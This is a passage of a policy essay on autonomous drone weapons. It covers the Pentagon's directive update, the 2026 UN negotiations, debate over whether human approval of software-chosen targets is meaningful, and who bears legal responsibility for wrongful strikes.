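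CSIS wants a broader definition of autonomous weapons that also covers software directing weapons from elsewhere. Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, already combines drone video, satellite images and other reports, and such systems may one day assign targets themselves. If software picked a truck and sent its location to a drone that only locked on, a review of the drone alone would miss the software's choice of target. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for a more modest update.

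### The American update is overdue

President Donald Trump's June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and review it every year after that. No revised directive appears to be public as of early December.

The memorandum's main purpose is to speed up the military's adoption of AI, and DefenseScoop reports that it reverses several of the Biden administration's oversight requirements. But according to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026), it also requires AI to be reliable and controllable, and the updated directive to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. According to CSIS, "controllability" means being able to monitor a system's results and take corrective action. That standard would be difficult to meet for any drone that finishes its attack without a link, if it were applied strictly to individual weapons. The Pentagon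 could instead apply it to the whole system, so that a commander who notices bad results can stop the next launch.

Written guidelines also don't guarantee compliance. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by a congressional watchdog. Officials acknowledged that Pentagon AI projects, which include weapons, do not always closely follow the department's guidelines. Those guidelines cover AI in general, so the finding does not show that anyone has violated Directive 3000.09.

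The Pentagon is building an organisation to use these weapons. Its group responsible for autonomous warfare started in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million, and CSIS puts the request for the 2027 fiscal year at roughly $54 billion, or 240 times as much. On 2 December, Vincent (2026) reported on the next steps towards a dedicated command in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

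### The UN talks after November 2026

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts or bans weapons that cause excessive injury or cannot distinguish between targets. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

An expert group spent three years drafting possible elements of an agreement, and a growing number of states supported using its text as a basis for negotiations. Stop Killer Robots (2025), a campaign for a treaty, counted 42 states that declared themselves ready to negotiate from it in September 2025. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70, including 66 of the convention's members, just over half of them.

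The United States moved the other way. Diplomats quoted in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) said its position had hardened over the previous six months. It preferred something like guidelines to a binding treaty, arguing that the laws of war already cover these weapons. Russia, India and Turkey supported that position. The United States and Russia proposed late changes and deletions to the experts' text. According to a United Nations transcript, the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September.

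The convention's review conference began in Geneva on 16 November, when Russia held up the proceedings in a dispute over the rights of observers, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, recounts how the proposal then shrank:

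| Time | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", partly to restate existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal force left open |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

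Russia's delegation reportedly said it had no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but news agencies reported the same outcome. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

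ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling the result a "significant achievement", though she conceded that it could be seen positively or negatively. Campaigners called it a delay. The work now has a deadline, which is some progress, but Russia or the United States can still veto a binding agreement in 2028. Some observers want to start a separate process outside the convention, which could produce a treaty sooner, but probably without the countries whose drones it would most need to cover.

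Ukraine's position is less clear. In October 2025, the Delegation of Ukraine (2025) reaffirmed its support for the convention and aligned itself with a European Union statement on conventional weapons. This does not show whether Ukraine would accept binding limits on drones it is developing during a war.

Even a treaty might leave out ordinary terminal guidance, as the ICRC's proposals do.

### Is human control an illusion?

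Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that the human-in-the-loop framework is "a nonsensical argument". He thinks operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the speed and authority of AI. He says everyone is happy when an operator agrees with the software and is right, but it ultimately changes nothing when the operator disagrees and is right.

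This argument fits some drones much better than others. A pilot who finds a truck in the video and marks it has no software recommendation to defer to. The pressure to defer is greater when the software proposes the target and the operator only confirms it, especially if the operator must review targets for several drones at once. If five drones are all due to strike within 20 seconds, the operator has an average of four seconds for each.

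Accurate software can also make careless approval hard to notice. If it proposes the right target 98 times out of 100, an operator who approves everything without looking will be wrong only twice, and the results will look much like those of an attentive colleague. An army could check for this by occasionally showing operators a false target in training and counting how many reject it. Hoskins's scenario is a thought experiment, whereas this test would show how often operators defer to the software.

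If an operator has the authority to refuse and uses it, the people in the wrongly chosen vehicle survive, so the claim that disagreement changes nothing goes too far. The misclassified Ukrainian soldier is also some evidence that people can catch the software's errors, although Bondar did not say whether anyone caught that one during a live attack. Human approval can become a formality in the way Hoskins describes, but that is a reason to give operators more time and better information, and it doesn't make approval worthless.

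Ukrainian officials and manufacturers say that people still choose the targets. Most of the evidence supports this claim for ordinary FPVs, but it is weaker for the long-range drones that place the tracking marker themselves, because it is unclear when the operator decides.

Others argue that a country fighting for its survival cannot wait for rules. Hoskins himself accepts much of this. "When facing an existential threat, you will use whatever means possible," he told UNITED24 Media, adding that international law will always clash with that to some extent. Bondar told Nover that Ukraine had no rules limiting military AI because it needed something efficient that could kill Russians. She called this "almost an official position".

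The argument is strong for terminal guidance. Letting a drone finish an attack on a verified target gives up little human judgement and may save the crew from repeating a dangerous mission. The argument is weaker for drones that choose their own targets, except far behind the lines, where fibre-optic cable is not a practical alternative.

The need to survive also doesn't explain why Ukraine would have to abandon limits it has already accepted. The laws of war bind it now, whatever happens in Geneva, and its own ministry reportedly forbids fully autonomous operation even during the war. If the ministry lifts that rule, the more relevant question will be what Ukraine gains militarily. The reported results of the "Terminator" test, at most three hits from ten drones, suggest that it would have gained little in 2024.

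### Who answers for a wrong strike?

States can at least agree that the machine cannot be the one in control. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), the UN expert group's March draft said that responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines, and it referred to a chain of human command and control. Nguyen and Horowitz write in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that NSPM-11 similarly places accountability for AI within the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators.

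A chain contains many people, and who should answer depends on what went wrong:

| What happened | Who would most likely have to answer |
|---|---|
| The pilot marked an ambulance that was plainly visible | The pilot |
| The lock jumped from a truck to an ambulance, a known weakness, on a busy road | The commander who allowed its use there, and the crew if they knew of the weakness |
| The manufacturer concealed tests in which the lock often jumped | The manufacturer, and perhaps officials who approved the module without testing it |
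| A drone with no radio searched a road and hit a bus | The commander who ordered the launch and whoever set the area and target types |

A pilot who marked the right truck and then lost the link could not have prevented the guidance from later jumping to another target. The pilot is the easiest person to blame, having touched the controls last, but blaming them would not correct any faults in the software, the order or the choice of road.

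Commanders usually have more influence than crews because they decide where crews may use guidance and can compare results across many attacks. They may not have been able to foresee the first time a tracker switches to a civilian car, but after 20 reports of the same error, they can no longer call it unforeseeable. Crews should be able to report bad locks without fearing punishment, because otherwise commanders may never learn of the pattern.

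Manufacturers know the most about how their software fails, but the laws of war apply mainly to states and to people taking part in the fighting. A company might face a claim under its contract or national law, but a family on the other side of the front would have little practical chance of bringing one. NSPM-11 requires American agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. If suppliers cannot restrict dangerous uses, the military should bear more of the responsibility for them.

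The state is the most dependable party to hold responsible, because it cannot shift responsibility to someone else in the chain. Under Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for everything its armed forces do, and must pay compensation for their violations where the case calls for it. Nobody has to prove which individual was at fault. But the state is liable only if the strike broke the law, and a strike that went wrong through an unforeseeable error after careful checks may have been lawful. People can then die without anyone being legally liable, as can happen with a stray shell.

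Proving what happened will often be harder than deciding who should be held responsible. Any record of what the tracker did after the link failed is on the drone, which normally destroys itself on impact.
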